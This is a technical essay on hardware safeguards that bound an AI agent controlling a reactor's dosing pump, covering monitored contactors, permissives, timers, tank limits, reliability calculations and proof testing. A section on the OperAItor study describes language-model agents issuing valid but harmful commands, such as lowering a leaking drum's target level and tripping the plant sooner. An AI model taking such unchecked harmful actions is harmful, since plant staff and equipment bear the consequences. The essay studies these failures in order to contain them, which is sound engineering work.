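If more than one person can open separate doors, the designer has to count one more door as frequently used. Coverage for a cell with one frequently used door and four others therefore drops from low to none when a second operator joins, even though the wiring is the same. If several doors are likely to be open together in normal work or servicing, the designer can claim no coverage. A more detailed method also considers the cabling and the type of signal, and can give a better result. With either method, the circuit can reach performance level d at most.

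These rules began as guidance, but in 2024 ISO moved them into a mandatory annex of ISO 14119, the standard for door switches and similar devices. Designers should now take the limits from that annex.

The dosing pump has no doors, but masking can still affect it. When the monitor watches only the whole feedback loop, K2's mirror contact already masks a short circuit across K1's mirror contact. Adding a second float could create another case. The two floats would form two channels, and the relay could detect a stuck float because only one channel would go off at a high level. But if PLC contacts were also wired in series with both channels so that the AI agent could trip the pump, each trip by the agent would turn both channels off and on together, which could clear the record of the stuck float.

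ISO's technical report allows no diagnostic coverage when contacts with a different function share the series circuit. The agent's stop signal should therefore have its own input on the safety relay. For doors, ISO likewise suggests a separate input for each switch. The alternatives are an extra contact on each switch, wired separately to the monitor, or switches that check themselves.

### What the analysis misses

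Hauke and colleagues point out that a real control system has an unlimited number of theoretically possible faults. Published lists include only a selection, and ISO describes the lists in its draft as non-exhaustive. For a new kind of component, the engineer may have to work out the possible faults from scratch. Omitting a fault can have serious consequences, as it did with the Therac-25, whose safety analysis left out programming errors.

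Integrated circuits are especially difficult to check this way. ISO's draft warns that one fault in a chip can disable both a safety function and the check on it. The designer of a pump circuit can't list every fault inside a safety relay that contains a microprocessor, so they have to treat the relay as a single block and rely on the manufacturer's analysis.

The method also starts from a failed part, so it can miss accidents that happen when every part works. For example, the table has a row for a timer that fails, but none for a working timer that the agent keeps restarting with very short pauses between doses. To find problems like this, the engineer also has to ask what unusual sequences of commands would do.

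Combinations soon become too numerous to check one by one. Without the double weld, the table has 21 faults, which make 210 pairs and 1,330 groups of three. The order in which faults occur can matter too, as it does with the doors. Starting from the hidden faults keeps the work manageable, but the engineer may still overlook a combination of faults that would each normally be detected quickly.

The table describes the circuit in the drawings, which may differ from the one in the cabinet. Before the plant handles chemicals, engineers can run the pump on water and cause some of the faults on purpose. They can disconnect the wire to K1's mirror contact, bridge that contact, or fit a temporary wire around K1, and compare the results with the table. If K2 opens in a test where the table lists it as staying closed, either the wiring or the analysis is wrong, and the engineers should find out which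 before they remove the test wires.

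## Limiting harmful commands that leave every reading correct

The dosing pump can pass all of these tests and still cause a runaway reaction, because a mirror contact only shows whether K1 is open, not whether it should be open.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which components interact dangerously although none has failed. Its method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), examines commands as well as components. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four ways a command can cause a hazard: the controller fails to give it when it is needed; gives it when it is dangerous; gives it too early, too late or out of order; or stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

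For the dosing pump, the harmful commands could look like this:

| Kind of command | Example |
|---|---|
| At the wrong moment | The agent doses while the reactor is cold. The ingredient collects without reacting, then reacts all at once when the reactor warms up |
| In the wrong order | The agent doses before adding the solvent that should dilute the ingredient and absorb the heat |
| Too often | A status message arrives late, so the agent repeats a dose that the pump has already delivered |
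| Too long | A dose lasts ten minutes instead of one and delivers about 1.7 litres instead of 0.17 |
| Harmful only in combination | The agent gives a normal dose after switching off the coolant pump to save energy |

In every row, K1's coil voltage, its contacts, the motor current and the flow agree. The table leaves out missing commands because a missed dose is safe, although a missing start command to the coolant pump would be unsafe.

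Harmful combinations of commands are the hardest to notice because each command looks harmless by itself. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* gives the example of a reactor that is dangerous if it contains catalyst while no water flows through its condenser, even though letting in catalyst and shutting off water are both ordinary operations.

*Inhalational Chlorine Injuries at Public Aquatic Venues* reports that a similar combination injured swimmers at a California water park. A chemical controller malfunctioned and let sodium hypochlorite and hydrochloric acid into the pool's recirculation line while the recirculation pump was off. The chemicals reacted there to form chlorine gas. Running the pump normally keeps a pool safe, but when staff restarted it, the gas reached the pool. Of about 50 people in the water, 34 fell ill.

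### The Aurora generator test

In 2007, the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by operating a circuit breaker at the wrong moments. The US Department of Homeland Security ran the test, which became known as Aurora. According to MuckRock's *Aurora*, the generator weighed 27 tons, and the test took almost a year to plan and three minutes to carry out.

The voltages of a generator and the grid both rise and fall many times a second, and they have to be in step before a breaker connects the two. If they aren't, the grid pulls the generator's rotor sharply towards its own timing, which puts a sudden twisting force on the shaft. EPRI's *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011) describes how the breaker repeatedly disconnected the generator and reconnected it out of step until the stress damaged it. Breakers are built to open and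 close, so each operation was valid, and an accurate position indicator would have shown nothing wrong.

Accounts differ on whether the generator had a synchronism-check relay, the usual protection, which blocks the breaker from closing unless the two voltages match. GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015) describes a test without this check, on the assumption that attackers had defeated it. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* reports that relay experts planned the test to reflect real conditions and disabled no such relays. Control Global's *18 years later* likewise reports that the test used existing relay settings. These accounts could all be true if the breaker had no synchronism check to disable. If a working check was in place, however, it did not protect the generator.

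#### Proposed protection and its cost

EPRI considers two strategies. One is to detect that the generator has separated from the grid and open its own breaker before anyone can reconnect it. The other is to prevent breakers from closing out of step, for which EPRI discusses several measures:

| Measure | Drawback |
|---|---|
| A synchronism-check contact in series with the closing circuit | Someone inside the substation could wire around it |
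| A lockout relay that needs a reset after every trip | Prevents automatic reclosing or remote control |
| A second closing contact, operated only on site | Prevents automatic reclosing and changes operating procedures |
| A delay of about two seconds before reclosing | Works only if other protection disconnects the generator during the delay |

EPRI considers the synchronism check the most effective of these. It is less confident about detecting separation, because a sudden change in load can look much the same. It rated eight detection methods on dependability (operating when needed) and security (not operating otherwise). Only a network of synchronised measurements across the grid scored high on both, and it was the most expensive. EPRI concludes that no method is completely reliable and warns that new protection could make the power supply less reliable.

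A Power Magazine article puts the price of a protective device at less than a few thousand dollars and estimates that a small utility would need 10 to 80 devices and a large one 1,000 to 24,000. At an assumed $3,000 each, the devices would cost the small utility $30,000 to $240,000 and the large one $3 million to $72 million, before installation. The article calls this relatively inexpensive because a stopped factory can lose over $1 million a day. But its writers had a stake in that conclusion, since they were employees of the only two utilities then installing the devices and consultants supporting them.

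### Permissive contacts

The synchronism check is a permissive, a contact that lets a command through only while some condition holds. On the dosing pump, the most useful permissive would be a coolant flow switch in series with K1's coil. The agent could request a dose at any time, but K1 would close only while coolant was flowing, and it would open if the flow stopped during a dose.

The switch has to come before the point where the wiring branches to K1's coil and to K3, the relay that detects welds. Both coils then lose their voltage when the coolant stops, and if K1 has welded, the monitor opens K2. If the switch were after the branch, K3 would stay energised and the monitor would not detect the weld.

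Swimming pools use the same principle. CDC's *Mini MAHC Annex Preventing Pool Chemical Injuries* (2018), which explains a model code for pools, requires the chlorine and acid feed pumps to switch off when recirculation flow stops. Winnebago County, Wisconsin, has pool operators test this by switching off the recirculation pump and, on pools built since February 2009, also by cutting flow to the flow sensor. The second test is valuable because a blocked pipe can stop the flow while the pump still has power. For the same reason, the dosing pump's permissive should depend on coolant flow rather than the coolant pump's contactor.

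A permissive can allow a harmful command if its reading of the condition is wrong. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (Nagpal, Gu and colleagues, 2022) describes a generator that staff unknowingly connected exactly out of step. A wiring error had inverted a voltage signal used by the automatic synchroniser, the operators' display and the synchronism-check relay, so all three were wrong. A permissive that relied on a coolant flow switch would have the same weakness if the PLC also used that switch to control the cooling.

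Equipment connected to a permissive can also bypass it. Energy Central's *Catastrophic Generation Event Analysis* describes a fault recorder that was monitoring the output of a synchronism-check relay. The recorder's input shorted and fed current to the breaker's closing coil, which closed the breaker and connected the generator out of step. On the dosing pump, a data logger should therefore have its own contact instead of sharing the wire to K1's coil.

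Even a perfect coolant permissive would allow most of the harmful commands in the first table, because it does not limit how often or how long the agent can dose once coolant is flowing.

### Interlocks between contactors

Some pairs of actuators must never run together. The standard example is a reversible motor with one contactor for forward and another for reverse. Closing both would short-circuit the supply, so manufacturers sell a mechanical interlock, a lever or slide between the two contactors that keeps one from closing while the other is closed. It works whatever the software commands, even if one contactor welds shut.

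If the reactor had a second feed pump for an ingredient that must not enter at the same time as the first, an interlock could keep the two pumps from running together. But their contactors would have to sit side by side, and if one welded shut, its pump would keep running and the other pump could not start.

An interlock also can't prevent one command from following another too closely. It would let a motor switch from forward to reverse while still spinning. It would not have prevented the chlorine release, because the acid and hypochlorite could have entered the stationary water one after the other and still mixed there.

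### Timers

A minimum-off timer keeps K1 open for a set time after each dose, and a maximum-on timer ends a dose that lasts too long. EPRI's two-second reclosing delay is a minimum-off timer for a breaker.

Suppose the recipe calls for a one-minute dose every ten minutes, or 1 litre an hour. The designer sets the maximum on-time to 75 seconds and the minimum off-time to 8 minutes. If the agent then demanded as much as possible, the pump would run for 75 seconds in every 555, so the most it could deliver would be:

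10 litres an hour × 75 ÷ 555 ≈ 1.35 litres an hour

Without the timers, it could deliver 10. The minimum-off time also protects K1's contacts from the wear of frequent switching.

Timers limit the rate of delivery but not the total amount. At 1.35 litres an hour, the pump would still deliver 30 litres in about 22 hours, which would be dangerous if the reactor was too cold to use up the ingredient. If a timer loses its count when its power is cut, an agent that could interrupt the supply could also start a new dose early. The timer should begin with a full off-period whenever its power returns.

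### Limits set by the size of the equipment

The size of a pump or tank can limit harm even if nothing detects the fault. After someone raised the lye dose at a Florida water plant in February 2021, CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* recommended safeguards such as a smaller chemical pump, a smaller reservoir, gearing on valves, and pressure switches. With these in place, an intruder who controlled the lye pump could not make the water dangerously alkaline. CISA says a small plant with little cybersecurity expertise can assess such limits by working out the worst case.

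Staff noticed the change at once and corrected it. CISA at first attributed it to unidentified intruders, but *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened* (ABC Action News, 2023) reports that, according to the FBI and the town's former manager, an employee probably caused it. A small tank protects equally against an intruder, an employee's mistake or an AI agent.

#### A 20-litre tank and a reactor that tolerates 30

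Suppose the reactor can absorb 30 litres of the ingredient without a runaway, even if it all reacts at once, as long as the solvent is in the reactor and the cooling works. The pump draws from a supply tank that holds 20 litres. Whatever the agent commands, the pump can't deliver more than 20 litres, and a full tank runs dry after two hours of continuous pumping.

This limit also covers faults that the contact readings don't show. The reactor receives no more than 20 litres even if both contactors weld, someone leaves a wire bypassing them, or the tank siphons into the reactor.

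The protection lasts only until the tank is refilled. If the first 20 litres are still unreacted and an operator adds another 15, the reactor could receive 35 litres in total. An automatic refill pump that the AI controller can run would remove the limit. The tank should have no permanent filling line, and the operator should refill it only after checking, without relying on the AI controller, that the last batch has reacted.

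Other changes can weaken the limit without anyone touching the pump:

- **Concentration:** if a supplier delivers the ingredient at twice the strength, 20 litres has the effect of 40.
- **Leftovers:** if 12 litres of unreacted ingredient remain from the previous batch, a full tank brings the total to 32.
- **Tank size:** someone tired of refilling the tank may replace it with a 200-litre drum.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

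Permissives, timers and small tanks are simple devices that restrict a complex one. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a well-known safety design. The complex component does the work because it performs better in normal operation, and a simpler monitor blocks any output outside a safe range. Engineers can then place the safety requirements on the monitor, which they can develop to a high standard far more easily than an AI system.

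The design requires the monitor to be able to intervene in every type of failure the complex component can have. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements still apply to the complex component, and someone has to show that it meets them.

Skoglund and colleagues examine an AI system that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which in extreme cases overheats uncontrollably. A monitor without AI uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to this. But it handles only some possible faults, and the AI part remains responsible for others, including some in which a signal sticks at a plausible value.

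To see how much such faults matter, the researchers fixed one bit of the voltage, current or temperature values in recorded battery discharge data at 0 or 1. The effects were hard to predict. Fixing a bit at 0 distorted the temperature data most, but those temperature faults disturbed the AI's estimates least. Voltage faults caused the largest errors. One of them had a significant effect only when the battery was below about 44% charge, so a test on a full battery would have missed it.

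The experiment shows that the estimator needs a monitor, but Skoglund and colleagues leave testing the monitor itself to future work. The monitor also uses voltage, so if it shares a voltage sensor with the AI, a stuck reading could make both wrong.

The same condition provides a way to check the dosing pump. The table below compares each harmful command with three of the hardware limits:

| Harmful command | Coolant flow permissive | Timers | 20-litre tank |
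|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing a cold reactor | Allows it | Slow the build-up | Keeps the total within 30 litres |
| Dosing before the solvent | Allows it | Slow the build-up | Not enough, because the 30-litre figure assumes solvent |
| Repeating a dose | Allows it | Delay the repeat | Keeps the total within 30 litres |
| Dosing for ten minutes | Allows it | End the dose after 75 seconds | Keeps the total within 30 litres |
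| Dosing without coolant | Blocks it | Slow the build-up | Not enough, because the 30-litre figure assumes cooling |

None of the three reliably prevents harm in the second row. The plant depends on the agent to add the solvent first unless the designer adds another permissive, such as a low-level switch that closes only when the solvent is in the reactor. When an AI system's behaviour is hard to verify, a switch is the easier way to ensure that the solvent goes in first.

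### AI agents under eleven interlocks

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language-model agents on a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. Eleven interlocks monitored pressures, temperatures and liquid levels. Each could override the agents' commands, and six also stopped the plant. The agents could change targets and start spare pumps, but they couldn't alter the interlocks' limits or bypass them.

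The researchers ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as a failed pump or a leak. They tried four language models and five ways of checking an agent's proposals:

- no check beyond whether the command was permitted;
- a second call to the same language model, acting as a judge;
- a simulation of the next 30 minutes;
- fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure;
- the fixed rules plus a simulation.

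Without agents, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. In the main series of 400 runs, the three larger models reduced this to 7 stops without a check and 5 to 8 with one, so checking made little difference. It mattered more for the smallest model, which had 13 stops without a check, 7 with the fixed rules, and 15 with the language-model judge.

These figures measure how well the agents kept production going. Stops usually happened because an interlock had worked as intended, so fewer stops don't necessarily mean a safer plant. The researchers ran each combination only once and paused the simulated plant while the agents were deciding, whereas a real plant would keep running.

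#### Permitted commands that made things worse

In one scenario, a drum that collects liquid from the column was leaking. An unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level. The new target was within the permitted range, but it made the plant draw liquid out faster. The low-level interlock stopped the plant after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 without an agent.

In another scenario, a vent valve on the reactor was gradually losing capacity. An agent with no check and one with a language-model judge kept adjusting the reactor's pressure target and the plant's throughput. Their changes upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the drum ran low after the original fault had cleared. Each command was valid, and the harm appeared outside the part of the plant the agents were trying to fix.

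#### An interlock that acts without effect

The vent valve also shows how an interlock can work correctly without achieving its purpose. The reaction produces hydrogen, and if the pressure reaches 4 bar, an interlock stops the heating and commands the vent to open fully. In the simulated fault, the valve can open only to 20%, so it releases less gas than it should, even though the interlock detects the pressure correctly and sends the right command.

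A log of interlock commands would show a successful response even if the interlock had failed, just as K1's coil voltage shows a successful stop even when K1's contacts have welded. The monitor therefore has to keep reading the pressure after the interlock acts, to check whether it worked. The same interlock also opens a separate blowdown valve, which gives the gas another way out.

The simulation gives the interlocks one advantage by letting them read the plant's true state. A faulty sensor can therefore send false readings to the ordinary controls but never to the interlocks.

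### How tight to make the limits

Tighter limits reduce the harm an agent can do, but they also restrict useful actions. The timers on the dosing pump allow 1.35 litres an hour, while the recipe needs 1. If the agent found that a well-cooled reactor could safely take 2, the plant couldn't use the faster rate. An AI controller is worth having mainly because it can adapt, and very tight limits leave it little to do that a simple timer couldn't.

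Strict checks can also block corrective commands. With one of the larger models, Vyas and Mercangöz found that the fixed rules led to 8 stops, compared with 7 with no checks. The rules often rejected proposals because of incomplete or inconsistent records, such as a missing procedural step. Each scenario was run only once, so the extra stop may have been chance, but the result shows why the number of rejected commands is a poor measure of safety.

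False trips also cost money. Vyas and Mercangöz assume that each plant stop costs $20,000, so one false trip a month would cost $240,000 a year. The figure is only illustrative, but such costs are why plant operators resist protection that is cheap to buy.

A limit doesn't have to stop the plant. The simulated plant has two pressure limits. At 4 bar, an interlock stops the heating and opens the valves, but production can continue, so this limit can be close to normal operating pressure. Another interlock restricts the feed and stops the plant only at 4.35 bar.

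The dosing pump can use the same arrangement. The timers and the coolant permissive act on K1 and only delay, shorten or block a dose, so the designer can set them fairly tightly. The high-level and high-temperature trips open K2 and require a manual reset, so they should be set further from normal operation, but still far enough from the danger point to act in time. If no setting meets both requirements, the plant needs a smaller pump or tank, or better cooling.

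## Calculating the remaining risk and setting test intervals

The timers, permissives and trips on the dosing pump mostly work by opening contactors K1 or K2, so they protect the reactor only if these contactors open. K1 and K2 need different calculations because K1 may open every minute and fails mainly through wear, while K2 may stay closed for months and can fail long before anyone notices.

### How switching wears out K1

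Manufacturers measure a contactor's life in cycles of one closing and one opening. B10D is the number of cycles by which 10% of a sample has failed dangerously. A dangerous failure of K1 usually means that it no longer opens. Hauke and colleagues list a typical B10D of 1,300,000 for a contactor switching its nominal load. Schneider Electric's *Low/High Frequency Switching Architecture* gives a similar value, 1,369,863, for a real motor starter.

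Two formulas turn cycles into years, where *n* is the number of cycles per year:

replacement time (T10D) = B10D ÷ *n*

mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) = B10D ÷ (0.1 × *n*)

T10D is the time by which 10% of the contactors have failed dangerously, and the plant should replace K1 by then. For K1, the results are:

| K1 switches | Cycles per year | Replacement time | MTTFD |
|---|---|---|---|
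| 10 times an hour | 87,600 | 14.8 years | 148 years |
| Once a minute | 525,600 | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| Once every 20 seconds | 1,576,800 | About 10 months | 8.2 years |

The factor of 0.1 comes from treating the failure rate as constant. If 10% of contactors fail by T10D at a constant rate λ, then 1 − e^(−λ × T10D) = 0.1. This makes λ about 0.1 ÷ T10D, and the mean time to failure is 1 ÷ λ.

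Real contacts fail more often as they wear, so an MTTFD of 148 years does not mean that K1 will last 148 years. Hauke and colleagues compare the constant failure rate assumed in the formula with a Weibull curve, a common statistical model of wear. On their curve, about 1% of contactors have failed dangerously at half the replacement time, 10% at the replacement time, and 57% at twice that time. A constant rate would give 5%, 10% and 19%. The formula therefore overestimates dangerous failures before the replacement time and greatly underestimates them afterwards.

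#### The effect of the AI controller

The contactor is the same in every row of the table. If an AI agent learned to keep the temperature steadier by dosing every 20 seconds instead of every six minutes, K1 would need replacing after about 10 months instead of almost 15 years.

The agent would also wear out K3, the relay that helps to detect a weld, because K3 switches whenever K1 does. Hauke and colleagues give relays a typical B10D of 20,000,000 with a small load and 400,000 with a nominal load. At one cycle every 20 seconds, K3 would last almost 13 years with a small load and about three months with a nominal load. K3 carries only a signal current, so the longer time is more likely, but the designer should check with the manufacturer. Omron's *For relays, what are the values of B10D* gives no B10D for its relays and suggests using their electrical durability, 100,000 operations at the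 rated load, as a guide.

Safety relays can have similar limits. IDEC bases the reliability ratings of some of its safety relays on at most 6,336 cycles a year at nominal load, or 316,800 at low load. These limits are ample for switching K2's coil, but using the same outputs to switch K1 once a minute would exceed the lower annual limit in less than five days.

According to ABB's *Functional safety and reliability data for Motor starting and protection* (2021), the contactor's manufacturer should supply the B10D, and the machine builder should calculate the MTTFD because it depends on the number of cycles. With an AI controller, that number can change after the calculation, for example when someone updates the agent.

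A hardware timer can limit how often K1 switches. With the eight-minute minimum off-time described earlier, K1 can't switch more than 65,700 times a year, even if the agent makes every dose as short as possible. K1 would then last at least 19.8 years by this calculation. A plant that needs more frequent doses can fit a cycle counter that the AI controller can't reset, and replace K1 and K3 when they reach their limits.

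A larger contactor also helps. Hauke and colleagues give a typical B10D of 20,000,000 for contactors that switch no more than about 20% of their rated load. But that figure typically applies to resistive loads such as heaters, and a motor's starting surge is harder on the contacts. The designer should ask the manufacturer for a value for the pump motor.

### From failure rates to performance levels

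ISO 13849-1 defines its performance levels by the average frequency of dangerous failures:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The level also depends on the circuit's Category, which describes its structure and how it behaves when something fails:

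| Category | Main requirement | Highest possible level |
|---|---|---|
| B | Basic safety principles, usually with one channel | b |
| 1 | As B, with well-tried components | c |
| 2 | One channel, with separate equipment that tests it | d |
| 3 | No single fault removes the protection | e |
| 4 | As 3, and undetected faults that accumulate do not remove it either | e |

If K1 were the only switch and nothing checked it, it could reach level c at 10 cycles an hour, level b at one cycle a minute, and only level a at one cycle every 20 seconds. Level c would also require K1 to count as a well-tried component.

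Very reliable parts can't make up for a weak structure, because the standard lets designers count an MTTFD of at most 100 years for each channel, or 2,500 years in Category 4. Hauke and colleagues explain that statistical proof of more than 100 years is highly questionable and that failures can have other causes, such as incorrect operation.

Designers can find the level a machine needs by using a chart that ABB reproduces. For a severe injury that people could hardly avoid, such as one from a bursting reactor, the chart gives level d if people are rarely nearby and level e if they often are.

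### What 99% diagnostic coverage means

ISO 13849-1 has a "high" band of diagnostic coverage above the three bands in the earlier table for door switches. In this band, automatic checks detect at least 99% of dangerous failures.

At one cycle a minute, K1 fails dangerously about once in 25 years on average. With 90% coverage, an undetected dangerous failure would occur about once in 250 years, and with 99% about once in 2,500. Claiming 99% instead of 90% therefore reduces undetected failures as much as fitting a contactor that fails a tenth as often.

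Designers usually claim 99% coverage for monitoring with mechanically linked contacts. This figure is not measured on the particular circuit but follows a convention in the standard, which lists typical checks and assigns each a coverage of 0%, 60%, 90% or 99%. A designer can instead calculate the coverage from a fault analysis, but the result depends on which faults the analysis includes. To demonstrate 99% coverage by experiment with 95% confidence, engineers would need to observe about 300 dangerous failures without the monitor missing any.

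DGUV's *Vierte Ausgabe der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the German accident insurers' summary of the current edition, explains that the standard doesn't require 100% detection because a fault analysis sometimes can't show that every conceivable dangerous failure is detectable. In Category 4, designers may disregard very unlikely undetected failures when considering how faults accumulate, but only if they document and verify this decision.

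The 99% coverage also depends on how the circuit responds. Hauke and colleagues assign weld detection 0% coverage if the monitor has no other way to stop the machine in time. The 99% for K1's weld detection therefore applies only while K2 works.

Coverage also depends on how often the check happens. For outputs monitored without active test signals, DGUV gives an example that allows 99% only if a test happens at least once a month, and 0% if tests happen less than once a year. K2's mirror contact could meet the monthly limit if the pump is reset every few weeks. If the pump runs for two years without a reset, K2's coverage could be zero even though its mirror contact works.

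An average can hide this problem because ISO 13849-1 gives more weight to the coverage of parts that fail more often. Suppose K1 switches once a minute and has 99% coverage, while K2 switches 12 times a year and has no coverage. The B10D formula gives K2 an MTTFD of more than a million years, so K2 has almost no weight and the average is still about 99%. Hauke and colleagues warn that designers must check whether a part without any diagnosis is compatible with the Category they claim.

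The coverage figure also applies only to failures of the parts in the analysis. In the earlier invented example, welds caused 60 of every 100 failed stops, so a monitor that detected 99% of welds would catch about 59 of those 100 failures. It would not detect a siphon, a wire around K1, or a dose that the agent misjudged. If someone bypassed the mirror contact, the real coverage of welds could drop to zero while the figure in the design documents stayed the same.

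### What self-tests miss in practice

Field data on monitored contactors is hard to find, but power companies have similar experience with protective relays, which are electronic devices that detect grid faults and signal circuit breakers to open. *Advancements in Relay Contact Output Self-Testing and Trip Circuit Monitoring Capabilities* (Wade, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of field returns from more than 3,300 relays, which found that the relays' self-tests could identify 75.1% of the failures.

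The failures that self-tests could not detect were distributed as follows:

| Part of the relay | Share of undetected failures |
|---|---|
| Display and controls | 36% |
| Inputs and outputs | 24% |
| Analogue inputs | 19% |
| Communications | 16% |
| Other | 5% |

A relay with a broken display can still protect the grid. Excluding display failures, inputs and outputs account for 37.5% of the failures that self-tests missed. About 16% of all failures were undetectable by self-tests and did not involve the display or controls.

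The 75.1% is not directly comparable with the 99% for linked contacts, because protective relays are much more complex than contactors and their output contacts usually have no linked contact to monitor them. The 75.1% may also be too high, because customers are less likely to return a faulty relay if nobody has noticed the fault.

The data is still relevant to the safety relay that controls K2, because that relay has similar inputs and outputs. Wade and colleagues point out that an output contact may sit idle for months or years and then have to work within milliseconds. Modern protective relays generally can't check that their output contacts have operated, so maintenance staff have to test them. Wade and colleagues propose a contact that measures its own voltage and current. They work for a protective relay manufacturer and so have an interest in the solution, but the gap they describe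 is a good reason to test K2 all the way from the level switch to the flow of liquid.

### The probability that K2 fails when needed

The B10D formula includes only wear from switching, so it gives K2 an implausibly long life. K2 can also fail while it stays closed, for example through corrosion or because a damaged cable keeps its coil energised.

ISO 13849-1 applies to protection that is needed more than once a year. DGUV notes that the standard refers designers to IEC 61508 for protection that is needed less often, as is common in the process industry. For this protection, engineers calculate the average probability that it will fail when needed.

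Suppose K2 has a constant rate λ of dangerous failures that no automatic check detects, and a perfect test every *T* hours. Just after a test, the probability that K2 has failed is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line to λ*T* just before the next test, so the average is:

λ*T* ÷ 2

If λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in about 114 years, and the test is yearly (*T* = 8,760 hours), the average probability of failure is 0.0044, or about 1 in 230.

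The engineer calculates how often an accident would occur by multiplying this probability by how often the protection is needed. If K1 switches 10 times an hour, it fails dangerously about once in 148 years, and an accident would occur about once in 34,000 years, when K2 also fails to stop the pump. If K1 switches every 20 seconds, an accident would occur about once in 1,900 years. These figures assume that the monitor detects every weld and that the plant replaces K1 on time.

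It is harder to estimate how often the agent will misjudge a dose and K2 will have to stop it. If the agent overfills the reactor once in ten years and K2 is the only protection, an overdose would go unstopped about once in 2,300 years. If an update makes the agent overfill the reactor once a year, that rises to about once in 230 years, although none of the hardware has changed. The standard doesn't help with this estimate because, according to DGUV, its software section contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI. The designer should therefore choose a pessimistic figure and, where possible, rely on physical limits such as a small supply tank.

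### Why common causes dominate

Suppose the designer adds another contactor in series with K2, with the same failure rate and the same yearly test. If the two fail independently, the probability that both have failed after *t* hours is about (λ*t*)². The average over the test interval is (λ*T*)² ÷ 3.

But some events, such as a short circuit in the motor cable, can disable both. Engineers use β for the share of each contactor's dangerous failures that have a common cause. The average probability that both contactors have failed is then approximately:

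(λ*T*)² ÷ 3 + βλ*T* ÷ 2

With β = 5%, the terms are:

- Independent failures: 0.00876² ÷ 3 = 0.000026
- Common-cause failures: 0.05 × 0.00876 ÷ 2 = 0.000219

The total is about 0.000245, or 1 in 4,100, and common causes account for about 90% of it. The extra contactor cuts the probability of failure by a factor of about 18. If the failures were completely independent, the factor would be about 170.

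A third identical contactor would reduce the total by only about 10%, because the same events could disable all three. Halving β would reduce it by about 45%. Common causes contribute more to the total than independent failures do at any test interval below about eight and a half years.

The value of β is uncertain. Hauke and colleagues say that engineers can hardly ever calculate it precisely for a particular circuit. A points system in IEC 61508 gives values from 0.5% to 10%. The simplified method in ISO 13849-1 assumes 2% for circuits that score at least 65 out of 100 on this checklist:

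| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Protection from contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Different technologies or designs | 20 |
| Separate signal paths | 15 |
| Protection from overvoltage, overcurrent and similar | 15 |
| Protection from heat, vibration and other conditions | 10 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Fault analysis | 5 |
| Training | 5 |

Two identical contactors with their wires in the same cable could score exactly 65 points if they earned full marks for everything except separation and the use of different technologies. The designer could then assume a β of 2%, although one crushed cable might disable both contactors. Hauke and colleagues say that experience justifies the method, but they acknowledge that it has no scientific proof. Even at 2%, common causes contribute more than three times as much as independent failures.

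The spring-closed valve in the dosing line pairs better with K2 than another contactor would, because a surge that welds contacts won't jam a valve. The valve has its own failure rate, though, and a failure of the shared safety relay could still disable both.

### A proof test that simulates a weld

A proof test is meant to reveal the faults that automatic checks miss. For the dosing pump, it can combine K3's test button with lifting the float:

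1. The technician checks that the reactor can safely take a normal dose and that the main isolating switch is within reach. They don't clean or operate K2 first, because that could free a sticking part and hide the fault.
2. The agent starts a dose, and the technician confirms that liquid is flowing.
3. The technician presses K3's test button to simulate a weld in K1.
4. K2 should open after the set delay, and the flow should stop. The technician records how long this takes. If the pump keeps running, they switch it off at the isolating switch and keep it out of service.
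5. The technician releases the button, and K2 should stay open.
6. After the dose has ended, the technician presses reset, waits for another dose, and lifts the float. K2 should open again.

Simulating a weld by pushing K1's armature in by hand is a weaker test because it holds the whole mechanism in. Even an ordinary auxiliary contact would then stay open and pass, although it might close after a real weld.

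The times from step 4 can give early warning of a problem. Wade and colleagues show 385 recorded trips of one circuit breaker over three years. The current in its trip coil varied by less than 15%, and its operating time by only a few milliseconds. If K2 has always opened in about 30 milliseconds and now takes 60, the plant should investigate, even if K2 still passes.

#### When the test is imperfect

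The formulas above assume that a test finds every hidden fault. Suppose it finds only 90% of K2's dangerous failures, and the other 10% remain until the plant replaces K2 after 20 years. The average probability of failure is then:

0.9 × 0.00438 + 0.1 × 0.0876 ≈ 0.0127

This is almost three times the figure for a perfect test. Testing monthly instead of yearly would reduce it only to about 0.009, because the test would keep missing the same faults. Inspecting K2 more thoroughly or replacing it sooner would help more.

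Tests can also cause faults. If a technician leaves the monitor disabled after one test in a thousand, and nobody notices until the next test, this adds 0.001 to the monitor's probability of failure, however often the plant tests it. The procedure therefore ends by lifting the float with no test button pressed and no temporary wires connected.

### How often to test

Hauke and colleagues cite minimum test frequencies from the door-switch standard ISO 14119 and from a recommendation by European test bodies. Relay and contactor outputs need a test at least once a month for level e in Category 3 or 4, and at least once a year for level d in Category 3.

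Category 2 has a stricter rule because it has only one channel to stop the machine. Tests must normally be at least 100 times as frequent as demands on the protection, unless the test happens on demand and stops the machine before harm occurs. If an agent overfilled the reactor once a year, this would mean about two tests a week.

The probabilities for K2 show how much the interval matters:

| | Tested yearly | Tested monthly |
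|---|---|---|
| K2 alone | 1 in 230 | 1 in 2,700 |
| K2 and an identical contactor, β = 5% | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 54,000 |

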